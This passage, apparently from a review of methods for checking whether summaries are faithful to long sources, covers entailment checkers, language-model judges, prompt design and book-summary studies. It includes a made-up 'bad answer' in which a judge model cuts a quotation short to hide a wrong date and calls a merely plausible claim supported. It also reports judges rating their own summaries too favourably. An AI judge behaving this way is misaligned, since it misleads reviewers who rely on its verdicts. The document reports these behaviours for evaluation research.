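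*MiniCheck* compares the checkers on about 13,000 claims from ten collections:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1% | $0.85 |
| SummaC, simple version | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |

The trained version of SummaC did badly here mainly because of its threshold, the score above which a statement counts as supported. Every checker in this test used the midpoint of its scale as the threshold. When the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each collection, as Laban and colleagues had done, SummaC rose to 71.3 per cent, while MiniCheck gained only 0.4 points. Someone checking a single summary of a dam report has no labelled examples for tuning a threshold, so the untuned figures are the relevant ones.

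GPT-4 is now an old model, so the near-tie is weak evidence about current ones. The tests also use short evidence. MiniCheck's training documents averaged under 200 words, and *MiniCheck* acknowledges that none of the ten collections requires a model to combine evidence from widely separated places.

### HallDetect and the input limit

BERT and its relatives read at most 512 tokens at a time, and every later design has to work around this. HallDetect, the method by Oukelmoun and colleagues that cuts the source at five sizes, from the whole text down to sixteenths, makes at most 31 checks per statement. The score of a statement c is:

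score(c) = maxₖ P(supported | k, c) − maxₖ P(contradicted | k, c)

Here k runs over all the chunks, and the two maxima can come from different chunks. S1 might score 0.96 − 0.03 = 0.93, and S4 might score 0.04 − 0.90 = −0.86. A statement that no chunk entails or contradicts scores close to zero.

For a summary with n statements, HallDetect then computes:

overall score = 1 − (score(c₁) × … × score(cₙ))^(1/n)

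If any statement scores zero or less, the overall score becomes 1. The program flags the summary if the overall score is at least 0.5, so a single clear contradiction always triggers a flag.

The program handles fabrications less predictably. Suppose the best support for S3 is 0.06 and the strongest contradiction is 0.04, so S3 scores 0.02, while every other statement scores 0.9. In a summary of six statements, the overall score is 0.52 and the program flags the summary. In a summary of ten, the overall score is 0.38 and the summary passes. If the two small probabilities are swapped, S3 scores −0.02 and the program flags the summary whatever its length. Whether the program flags a summary containing an invented meeting may thus depend on the difference between two numbers close to zero. Here too, the scores of the individual statements are a safer guide than the overall score.

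In the main test, on summaries of news articles, HallDetect caught between 96 and 100 per cent of the unfaithful summaries, and between 58 and 64 per cent of its flags were right. When the same entailment model judged the whole summary against the whole article, it caught only 52 per cent, but 83 per cent of its flags were right. On summaries of dialogues, nearly four in five of HallDetect's flags were wrong. Oukelmoun and colleagues have not compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, and they name that comparison as the most important next experiment.

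When the source exceeds the input limit, the larger chunks do not fit and the program cuts off the excess. An article of 750 words has about 1,000 tokens, so even in the main test the model probably read only the first half of the whole-article chunk. For the dam report, this chunk has 200,000 tokens and the model reads the first 500. It also reads the first 500 tokens of each half, each quarter and so on. But the larger parts begin at practically the same places as the smaller ones, so the 31 checks cover only 16 different stretches of text, which total 8,000 tokens, or 4 per cent of the report.

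If Adeyemi's letter could be anywhere in the report, the program would miss it 96% of the time and find no support for S1. Sixteen parts can cover at most about 8,000 tokens, so a longer source needs chunks of a fixed size.

### Combining chunks into one verdict

Two studies from 2025 tried to account for how the parts of a long document fit together. In the first, *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder, the part of the model that turns text into numbers. Their model splits the source and the summary into chunks and converts each chunk into one list of numbers. Another layer then learns which chunks matter most and combines the lists into a single verdict. In principle, one such layer can handle 512 chunks of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, which would be enough for the dam report.

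The researchers trained and tested the model on book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens and expert-written summaries of those chapters. They had GPT-4o plant an error in about half of the summaries, by adding an invented sentence or rewriting a sentence to contradict the original. The new model processed about 19 summaries a second, compared with fewer than one for GPT-4o-mini.

Its accuracy is harder to establish because the reported figures conflict. Liu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 67 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. They also report that the model caught 73 per cent of the altered summaries and that 54.5 per cent of its flags were right. Since 52 per cent of the test summaries contained an error, its balanced accuracy would then be only about 53 per cent. AlignScore, which was not trained on these chapters, did no better than guessing, as 50 per cent of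 its flags were right.

The design is also weak for this purpose because the model reduces 500 tokens to one list of numbers before it compares the source with the summary, and a detail such as the date of a meeting could easily get lost. It also gives a single verdict on the whole summary, so the reviewer cannot tell which sentence to doubt or where to look.

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, kept the existing checkers but changed how the source is split beforehand and how the scores are adjusted afterwards. They used a parser that represents a text as a tree, in which some clauses carry the main point and others support it. In 293 summaries of scientific papers and government reports, errors were more common in sentences that were less central to this tree, and sentences with errors tended to have several clauses. They therefore lowered the scores of such sentences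 by raising each score to a power. A score of 0.8 raised to the power 1.5, for example, becomes 0.72. They also split the source along the branches of its own tree, so that a chunk is less likely to end in the middle of an argument.

The table gives results as AUC for MiniCheck, applied to one summary sentence at a time:

| Source | Average words | MiniCheck | With tree-based chunks | With both changes |
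|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 2,008 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Scientific papers | 4,407 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Legal opinions | 2,874 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sets of news articles | 669 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Most of the gain on long documents came from the chunks. But they also lowered AlignScore's result on the legal opinions from 0.74 to 0.59, and with only 50 legal summaries, chance may explain part of both changes. The fall on news articles has clearer causes, since several separate articles do not form one tree and MiniCheck already gave the unfaithful sentences high scores in many cases.

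Lowering the scores of complicated sentences assumes that errors usually occur in them. S3 would lose points for having two clauses, but so would a true sentence with the same structure. Complexity also stops being a clue if a splitter has already turned the summary into simple statements. The study does support checking one sentence at a time. On summaries of scientific papers, MiniCheck's AUC was 0.79 when it checked individual sentences and 0.62 when it received whole summaries. The longest sources averaged about 6,200 words, a twenty-fourth of the length of the dam report, and none of them was a story.

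### Changing the wording but not the facts

A good checker should give the same score to two summaries that say the same thing in different words. Mujahid and colleagues tested whether six checkers do this: MiniCheck (a larger version with seven billion parameters), AlignScore, both versions of SummaC, BARTScore, and UniEval, which treats evaluation as a set of questions. They used 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 long answers drawn from several computer science papers. People wrote all the original summaries and answers. The sources averaged between 6,100 and 14,700 tokens.

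GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways. It paraphrased the text, simplified its sentences, replaced words with synonyms, used a narrower vocabulary, compressed it, introduced negations that should leave the meaning unchanged, and inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two rewrites that lowered scores the most in the legal set:

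| Checker | Judgments: original | Compressed | Negated | Stories: original | Compressed | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| SummaC, simple | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| SummaC, trained | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
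| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Rewriting summaries with negation, in a way meant to preserve their meaning, halved the scores of the two steadiest checkers, MiniCheck and UniEval. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that the checkers handle logical form badly, but the rewrites are partly to blame. In their printed example, the original states that a certain kind of program learns from observations of fluids, and the "equivalent" version states that it does not. A checker should score that version lower. A separate entailment model classified between 54 and 68 per cent of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5 per cent for any other rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this to negation spread across several clauses, but they did not check the sentences by hand, so it is unknown how much of the drop is the checkers'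 fault.

Compression lowered AlignScore by about a fifth on the judgments and by more than a third on the stories, but hardly changed MiniCheck. A shorter sentence has to draw on more of the source, so a checker that looks for one closely matching passage will find less support for it. The inserted sentence raised most checkers' scores. It came from the source, so it was easy to support and raised the average. On the judgments, the trained version of SummaC rose from 0.33 to 0.42. A summariser that copies a few irrelevant sentences from the source could partly hide an invented one in the same way.

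Mujahid and colleagues also varied the amount of text around each retrieved sentence, from none to two sentences on either side. On the judgments, AlignScore rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck from 0.47 to 0.60, while both versions of SummaC gained at most 0.03. Legal reasoning often runs over several sentences, so the wider window probably supplied missing evidence. But more text also gives a checker more chances to find false support for something like S3, and this experiment could not have detected that because it included no summaries known to be unfaithful.

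On the judgments and the stories, scores fell for statements that resembled many parts of the source, most sharply with AlignScore and BARTScore, while MiniCheck and UniEval were steadier. Summaries of long documents are meant to make these broad statements.

The most worrying scores are for the original story summaries. When MiniCheck received only the retrieved passages, these summaries averaged 0.11 with no surrounding sentences and 0.19 with two on either side. Most of these checkers return scores near 0 or 1, so these averages suggest that MiniCheck rejected more than four in five of the summaries' sentences. The average of 0.56 in the table apparently comes from giving MiniCheck the whole story, and would still mean that it rejected more than two sentences in five.

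The study had no human judgments of these summaries, so some of the rejected sentences may be wrong. But the collection's creators chose the summary writers for their expertise, and these writers are unlikely to have invented most of what they wrote. A checker with this false-alarm rate would be useless on a story, because readers could not tell the flag on an invented scene from the many flags on real ones.

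### Where a small model is enough

Entailment models work well on statements that one short passage can settle, such as S1 and S4. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared several checkers on about 3,000 hand-labelled claims from biographies. MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 0.83 and GPT-4o 0.84. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) made a much smaller comparison, on 56 pairs of claims and evidence. An entailment model and a prompted language model each agreed with the human labels 84 per cent of the time, and the researchers chose the entailment model because it was cheaper.

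Someone with a tight budget can use both kinds of model. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which checks reports by AI research assistants, describes a procedure that retrieves up to five chunks of 15 sentences for each claim. If an entailment model gives a probability above 0.99 that a chunk supports the claim, the program accepts it. All other claims go to a larger language model. In the dam summary, even S1 would go to the larger model, because its probability of support is only 0.96. The first step is risky because the program doesn't recheck the claims it accepts. If the entailment model wrongly gave a probability above 0.99 that the passage about the January meeting supports S3, the program would accept the fabrication in S3.

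These models also make it easy to point to evidence, because the program can store the passage with the highest probability of support and the one with the highest probability of contradiction. A reviewer who reads them can confirm S1 or correct S4 within a minute. MiniCheck doesn't explain its verdicts, so the passages have to be short enough for the reviewer to see what the verdict is based on.

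These methods fail when no single passage is sufficient. Suppose the summary states that Price knew of the danger for five days before he ordered the evacuation. Page 40 of the report contains Adeyemi's letter, page 190 records that Price read it on 4 March, and page 212 gives the time of his order. The statement is true, but no single page establishes it, and a chunk of 350 or 500 tokens would not include all three passages. The checker would therefore give this sound inference the same verdict as the invented meeting.

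Statements that something didn't happen cause the same difficulty. A summary might correctly state that nobody warned the hospital. Unless the inquiry said so explicitly, no passage supports the statement, and the evidence is that the report's 300 pages mention no warning. Entailment models compare a statement with a passage, so they can only show that each passage neither supports nor contradicts it. To distinguish the true inference and the true statement of absence from S3, a person or a larger model has to consider the whole report.

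## Setting up a language model as judge

A *language-model judge* is a general language model that takes all or part of a source and a summary and assesses whether the source supports the summary. Unlike a small entailment model, it can process a whole report, so it could in principle connect Adeyemi's letter on page 40 with Price's order on page 212. It can also generate reasons for its verdicts. But it needs written instructions, and several choices in writing them change the verdicts.

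### The whole summary or one statement at a time

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tried both on four collections of summaries, mostly of news articles and meetings. The table gives average balanced accuracy:

| Judge | One statement at a time | Whole summary, two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.8% | 58.6% and 58.2% |
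| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 72.3% | 74.4% and 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% and 77.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 75.0% and 76.2% |

The smallest judge did much better with single statements, and the larger ones did slightly better with the whole summary. Part of the difference may come from prompt wording, because the judges received the single statements with a third prompt.

Judging statements one at a time still seems better when a reviewer needs to know which sentence to strike out, but the judge's mistakes add up. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 per cent of them, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, a judge would get two or three sentences wrong in a 25-sentence summary.

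### The whole source or selected passages

Retrieved passages take less computation to process than the whole source and are easier for a reviewer to reread, but the search may miss the relevant one. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) used eight sets of summaries, with average source lengths ranging from about 770 to 7,600 words. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 64.1 per cent with the whole source in the prompt. When it judged each summary sentence against each document or section separately, and the program kept the most favourable verdict, its balanced accuracy was 63.3 per cent.

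The two figures are nearly tied, and neither is good. Having the whole source probably matters most for a statement like S3, which a judge cannot rule out from a few passages.

### What to ask

The prompt first has to state what counts as an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human labels of whether answers were factually correct. When asked about faithfulness, most judges flagged many answers that people had labelled correct. Asking about factual correctness instead generally improved agreement, while changing only the prompt's structure made no detectable difference. A judge asked only to find "hallucinations" in the dam summary might therefore apply the wrong criterion.

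Some prompts deliberately let the judge use outside knowledge as well as the source document. Liu and colleagues asked the judge for a faithfulness score from 1 to 5 and let it consult outside references for general knowledge. This could lead the judge to accept an invented road inspector if she shared her name with a real person.

The prompt also has to say how strongly the evidence must support a claim. The prompt in *VeriTrail* (2025) counts a claim as supported only if a careful reader would naturally infer all of it from the evidence, without assumptions or outside information. In the prompt's example, evidence that John worked on several team projects is not enough to support the claim that he stresses the importance of collaboration in driving innovation.

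A graded answer can hide a single fabrication, just as an average can. The judge prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) offers five answers, ranging from none of the text being faithful to all of it. A long summary with one invented meeting would presumably get the second-best answer, as would one with a single wrong date. Asking for a yes or no on each statement avoids hiding the fabrication but, like MiniCheck's two verdicts, does not separate S3 from S4.

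Finer categories are useful only if the judge can tell them apart. When Tamber and colleagues added a category for harmless additions (true details absent from the article), their best judge used it for only 10 of the 84 summaries that people had placed in it. For the dam report, three answers seem a reasonable compromise: supported, contradicted and not found. The last two both count as failures, so confusing them does little harm.

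Telling the judge that the text contains a fabrication, and asking it to find the fabrication, may lead it to flag sound statements. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows this risk, although it tested chains of reasoning and not summaries. With a general prompt, the judge found 31 per cent of omitted steps. Defining three error types in the prompt raised this to 79 per cent without adding false alarms. Also telling the judge to look for missing premises raised it to 90 per cent, but the false-alarm rate on sound chains rose from 20 to 50 per cent, and the judge became worse at spotting the other two error types. If those rates held for a summary with 24 sound statements, the judge would wrongly flag twelve instead of about five.

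The definitions are worth including, though they may help less with detecting fabrications, because wording made little difference to how often the judge found invented content. The prompt should not mention an expected number of errors. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that such a number distorts the model's count.

### Quotations that a text search can confirm

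Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four treatment guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program looked for each quotation in the guideline. A language model then decided whether the quotation supported the whole claim, and it agreed well with two human annotators. Four of the models show the range:

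| Model | Claims with a confirmed quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Claims fully supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models can copy accurately, but many quote too little. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation mentioned only the aspirin, not the week. When another model searched the same sections for better quotations, it found most of the missing support (last column). An incomplete quotation is therefore a reason to search again before calling the statement invented. Requiring support for every part of the claim also improved most models' results.

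These conditions were favourable because Zhang and colleagues wrote questions answerable from the guidelines. They expect worse results where the evidence is absent, as it is for S3.

The text search needs to tolerate small mismatches, since a scanned report may contain odd spaces or broken words. Zhang and colleagues accepted small differences in capitals and symbols, and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) accepted any quotation sufficiently similar to a passage in the source. With the threshold at 80 per cent similarity, its search could not find 7.7 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's quotations, or 1.4 per cent in a count that apparently leaves out tables and figures.

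Both kinds of tolerance are dangerous for the dam report. "3 March" and "8 March" differ by one character, so a sentence with the wrong date would easily pass at 80 per cent. An ellipsis can join the start of a sentence about one meeting to the end of a sentence about another. It is safer to ignore only spacing, capitals and quotation mark style, and to look up the text on each side of an ellipsis separately.

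### A prompt for the meeting on 8 March

Put together, these choices might produce the following prompt for S3, with the full report attached:

> Decide whether the attached inquiry report supports this statement: "On 8 March Ruth Adeyemi and Mayor Daniel Price met and agreed to delay the evacuation." Use only the report, even if you know about these events from elsewhere. Check who took part, what they did and when. Answer "supported" if a careful reader of the report would conclude that every part of the statement is true, "contradicted" if the report conflicts with at least one part, and "not found" otherwise. For "supported" or "contradicted", copy the complete sentences that justify your answer, word for word, with page numbers. For "not found", copy the closest passage and name the parts of the statement that it lacks.

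The wording does not hint that anything is wrong, and it tells the judge what to do when there is no evidence. Researchers have also used novels to test whether the judge should reason step by step and whether the summary should come before or after the source.

Here are a good and a bad answer, both made up:

| | Verdict | Quotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Not found | "Ms Adeyemi met the Mayor on 14 January to discuss the spillway." (page 61) | The two met, but in January. The passage mentions no evacuation. |
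| Bad | Supported | "Ms Adeyemi met the Mayor" (page 61) | The two were in regular contact before the flood, so a meeting on 8 March fits the report. |

The bad answer would pass the text search because the quoted words do appear on page 61. But the judge cut the sentence off just before the date that would have exposed the error, and it treated a claim that is merely consistent with the report as one the report supports. A program can guard against the first fault by showing the reviewer the complete sentence and the ones around it. A person has to check for the second, which takes only a minute.

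### Adding labelled examples, opposing arguments or training

Tamber and colleagues improved their judge by showing it errors that people had already marked. Their method, FaithJudge, uses a collection of 75 articles, each summarised by ten models. The articles were hard cases, chosen because existing checkers had disagreed about their summaries. To judge one summary, the model also reads the other nine summaries of the same article, with the invented or distorted words marked and labelled. The best judge without such examples had a balanced accuracy of 68.8 per cent on this collection, while o3-mini reached 84.0 per cent with them (recall 0.81, false-alarm rate 0.13). Recall rose as the number of examples grew.

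This is the largest gain of its kind in these studies, but somebody first has to mark up several summaries of the same source. That could be worthwhile for an organisation comparing ten models on one inquiry report, but not for a person with a single summary. The articles were also very short, from a pool with a median length of about 217 words.

Examples from other texts seem to help less. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked judges to sort summaries into those that were faithful, those with true additions and those with false additions. Adding three labelled examples to the prompt raised the F1 of a small Llama model from 0.33 to 0.37, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 0.46.

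Another approach has models argue opposing sides. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it in MSumBench, a collection of labelled summaries in English and Chinese. For each summary sentence, one model, the Advocate, collects evidence that the source supports it. Another, the Skeptic, collects evidence that the source does not and names the type of error. Both cite numbered source sentences. A third, the Adjudicator, checks their arguments against the source and proposes a verdict. All three were copies of Llama 3.1 70B with different instructions. For S3, the Advocate would probably cite the January meeting and the Skeptic would point to its date, giving a reviewer the comparison they need.

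In MSumBench, people made the final decision after reading both arguments. Two experts later relabelled 624 sentences, and the annotators' labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8 per cent against the experts' labels. The figure was 80.1 per cent for an earlier collection, whose annotators had seen a single model's verdict. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the summaries also differed. But 95 per cent of the wrong labels in the earlier collection matched the model's verdict, so its annotators had apparently agreed with the model by default. Min and colleagues did not test the three models without people, so the gain has been shown only for assisted reviewers, not for an automatic judge.

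The remaining option is to train a small model for the job. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed FaithLens from Llama 3.1 8B to return a verdict and an explanation. In the first of two training stages, a larger model wrote verdicts and explanations for existing pairs of documents and claims. The team discarded an example if its verdict was wrong, if its explanation did not make the small model more confident of the right answer, or if the example did not help with a varied set of other cases. This left 28,000 of 52,000 examples.

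The second stage trained the model on new pairs, with a reward for each correct verdict. The model received another reward if its explanation led a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained for this task to the correct verdict, on the theory that an explanation is clear if a weaker model can use it.

FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4 per cent across twelve test sets. The same model scored 56.3 before training, a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 80.7 and GPT-5.2 scored 86.1. Most of the advantage over simpler training came from careful selection of examples. The score fell to 81.2 without that selection, but only to 85.7 without the reward for explanations. People who compared 120 explanations with GPT-4o's found those from FaithLens more informative in 47 per cent of cases and less informative in 12 per cent.

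FaithLens outputs only "faithful" or "hallucinated", so S3 and S4 would again get the same verdict. Eleven of the test sets come from the collection behind MiniCheck, where the evidence is short. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate only the explanations that accompanied correct verdicts. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict could mislead a reviewer more than no explanation would, and the ratings do not show how often that would happen.

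### The order of the source

A verdict should not depend on where in the source the evidence stands. To test this, Wan and colleagues measured how similar each document or section was to the summary, and then moved the most similar ones to the beginning, the middle or the end. GPT-4o judged the same summaries each time. The table gives its balanced accuracy:

| Source | Original order | Relevant parts first | In the middle | Last |
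|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 57.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| Medical papers | 80.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Sets of news articles | 52.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Sets of conflicting news articles | 57.4% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

The largest shift was 7.8 points, on the first set of news articles. Those articles had no natural order to disturb, so the arrangement should have made no difference. Some of the shift may be chance, because the set had only 90 summaries. No position was best on all five sets. Averaged over the sets, accuracy was about 1.5 points lower with the relevant parts in the middle than at either end. That effect is small, but these sources were short, and in a 300-page report nearly all of the text is in the middle.

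Wan and colleagues recommend judging each document separately and keeping the most favourable verdict, so that the order doesn't matter. In their tests, this lowered average accuracy by less than one point. For the dam report, the program would judge S3 against each chapter. As with small chunks, this creates more chances of false support, and the judge can't combine evidence from two chapters. The program could instead run the judge twice with the chapters in a different order and send any statement whose verdict changes to a person, but Wan and colleagues did not test that.

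### A judge's own summaries

A model that wrote the meeting on 8 March into a summary because it was plausible may accept it for the same reason when checking the summary. Min and colleagues compared models' scores for their own summaries with other models' scores for the same summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries too favourably, but Llama 3.1 70B rated its own too harshly. Tamber and colleagues also found no simple favouritism by judges towards their own responses. Two of their three judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash as having the fewest unfaithful responses, while Gemini itself put o3-mini narrowly ahead.

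The bias is therefore not universal, but *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) notes that it persists even when the judge does not know who wrote a text. The study used judges from other model families to identify unjustified preferences. Adjusting the tested model's internal computations as it judged reversed up to 97 per cent of these preferences on summaries of BBC articles and worked better than prompting. This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

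The practical remedy is to use a judge from a different company than the summariser, or to use several judges. Tamber and colleagues tested a panel of three models that decided by majority vote. On their hard collection the panel scored 80.7 per cent, lower than o3-mini alone, although panels helped on some other tasks. A panel limits the influence of any one model's biases, but it does not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate.

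### Sources that the judge already knows

A judge may also answer from what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that followed its instructions would accept any candidate that matched the new reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, mostly because it rejected candidates that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent. The effect was stronger when the replacement was a famous person.

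These were short answers, but Qi and colleagues found a related weakness in summaries. They inserted true or false descriptions of people and places into correct summaries, such as the statement that Belfast is a city of the United Kingdom. Judges had the most trouble with the true additions, which were absent from the source but matched the judges' background knowledge.

The dam report is too obscure for a model to have memorized, but press coverage could cause the same problem. If early news stories credited Adeyemi with the evacuation order, a judge trained on them might approve S4 even though the inquiry found otherwise.

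The problem is more serious with famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books, and some of them entirely.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested how well models can summarise books from memory. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 25 classics five times from memory and five times from the full text. The same two models then compared every summary from memory with every summary from the text and chose the more complete one. Each book's score could range from −25, if the summaries from the text always won, to 25, if those from memory always won.

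For most books, summaries written from the text beat those written from memory, often with scores below −20. But summaries from memory often won for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. For *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, Gemini's summaries from memory scored between 19 and 25. One reason is that some of the summaries it wrote from the text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete.

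The judges in this experiment never saw the books, and they compared the summaries for completeness, not faithfulness. A summary written from memory could have won partly by including scenes that are not in the book. Still, the result shows that a model can know a famous plot well enough to give a confident verdict on a summary without using the text in its prompt. A judge's success with *Hamlet* is therefore poor evidence that it would read an unknown 300-page report carefully. A judge may also remember the wrong version of a story. A summary of *Frankenstein* might give the scientist a hunchbacked assistant, who comes from the films, and a judge relying on memory might not flag the error.

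Lee and colleagues tested a firmer instruction to follow the reference. It reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but that is not enough. Step-by-step reasoning increased the loss on those questions to 66.2 points, though it reduced the loss when the replacement answers were plausible. Judging by GPT-5, switching to a newer model helped most.

Confirmed quotations should also help, because once a search has found a quoted sentence in the source, it does not matter whether the judge read it or remembered it. None of these studies tested quotations against this bias. Another check that takes little effort is to ask the judge for a verdict without giving it the source. Du and colleagues used the same idea to remove questions that models could answer without the book. If the judge confidently approves a statement without the source, its approval with the source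 is weak evidence until somebody has read the quoted passage.

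## How well language-model judges do on whole books

A language model that has memorised *Hamlet* can check a summary of it without using the text in its prompt. A fair test therefore needs books that the model has never seen and people who have read them. Kim and colleagues had both in early 2024, when they compiled FABLES, a collection of statements from book summaries. The models they used are now old, but readers who knew the books judged every statement.

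### What readers found in summaries of new books

The 26 books came from lists that the 14 readers supplied. Almost all were novels from 2023 or 2024, and they averaged 121,000 tokens. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into the 3,158 statements. Each reader then judged all five summaries of a book, with the text open alongside and a keyword search to find quotations. The readers' fees came to about $1.65 per statement.

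| Summariser | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Reader could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Most statements were faithful, but only four of the 130 summaries consisted entirely of faithful statements, and Claude 3 Opus wrote none of those four.

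Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful statements. The largest group, 38.6 per cent, misreported the state of a character or relationship. One summary said a character's father pressured him to join the family business, when in the book the father bribes people to get his son the job he wants. Another 31.5 per cent misreported events. Wrong claims about causes and about the book as a whole (for instance, that its story is not told in order) each made up 11.2 per cent, and wrong accounts of a character's thoughts and feelings made up 7.5 per cent.

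The book directly contradicted 36.8 per cent of the false statements, but for 50.2 per cent the reader had to infer the error from what the characters did elsewhere in the book.

### A judge with the whole book in its prompt

To test whether a model could replace the readers, Kim and colleagues took seven of the shorter books and asked a model to judge 723 statements about them, one at a time. The readers had marked 654 of these statements as faithful and 69 as unfaithful.

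| Judge and evidence | F1 on faithful statements | F1 on unfaithful statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the readers' own quotations | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five passages from a keyword search | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The F1 of 0.96 on faithful statements is little evidence that the judge can find errors. A judge that approved all 723 statements would find none, yet it would score 0.95, because 654 of the statements are faithful, which gives it a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1.

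Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 31 of the 654 faithful ones, for a recall of 0.59, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a balanced accuracy of 0.77. GPT-4 Turbo caught 28 unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 48 faithful ones. At Claude's rates, a judge checking a dam summary with 24 faithful statements and the invented meeting in S3 would wrongly flag about one faithful statement, and would miss the meeting about four times in ten.

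GPT-4 Turbo was especially likely to miss errors in its own summaries, detecting only 3 of 17. Claude detected 9 of the same 17, though the sample is small.

The readers' quotations were poor evidence. They averaged about 195 tokens and often used "she" or "he" where the statement used a name. A judge given only the quotation lacks the context that a reader who knows the book can fill in.

The test was also easier than the real task, because Kim and colleagues left out the statements that readers had marked as partly supported or impossible to verify. They excluded 143 statements from these seven books, about one in six. S3 might well have been excluded too, since a reader who remembered the January meeting could have marked it partly supported.

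About three quarters of the errors that the judges wrongly approved required evidence from several places in the book, compared with 63 per cent of all the unfaithful statements in the seven books. At the prices of the time, using Claude 3 Opus as the judge cost $1,070 for the 723 statements, or about $1.48 each, only slightly less than paying a person who had read the book.

A later experiment suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant passage. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, had models answer questions about 16 novels, which averaged 101,000 tokens. They wrote each question from a single passage of about 4,000 tokens. Three graduate students labelled 600 sentences sampled from the answers. GPT-4o agreed with their labels on faithfulness 52.9 per cent of the time when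 given the whole novel, and 91.6 per cent of the time when given only the passage behind the question and a different set of instructions.

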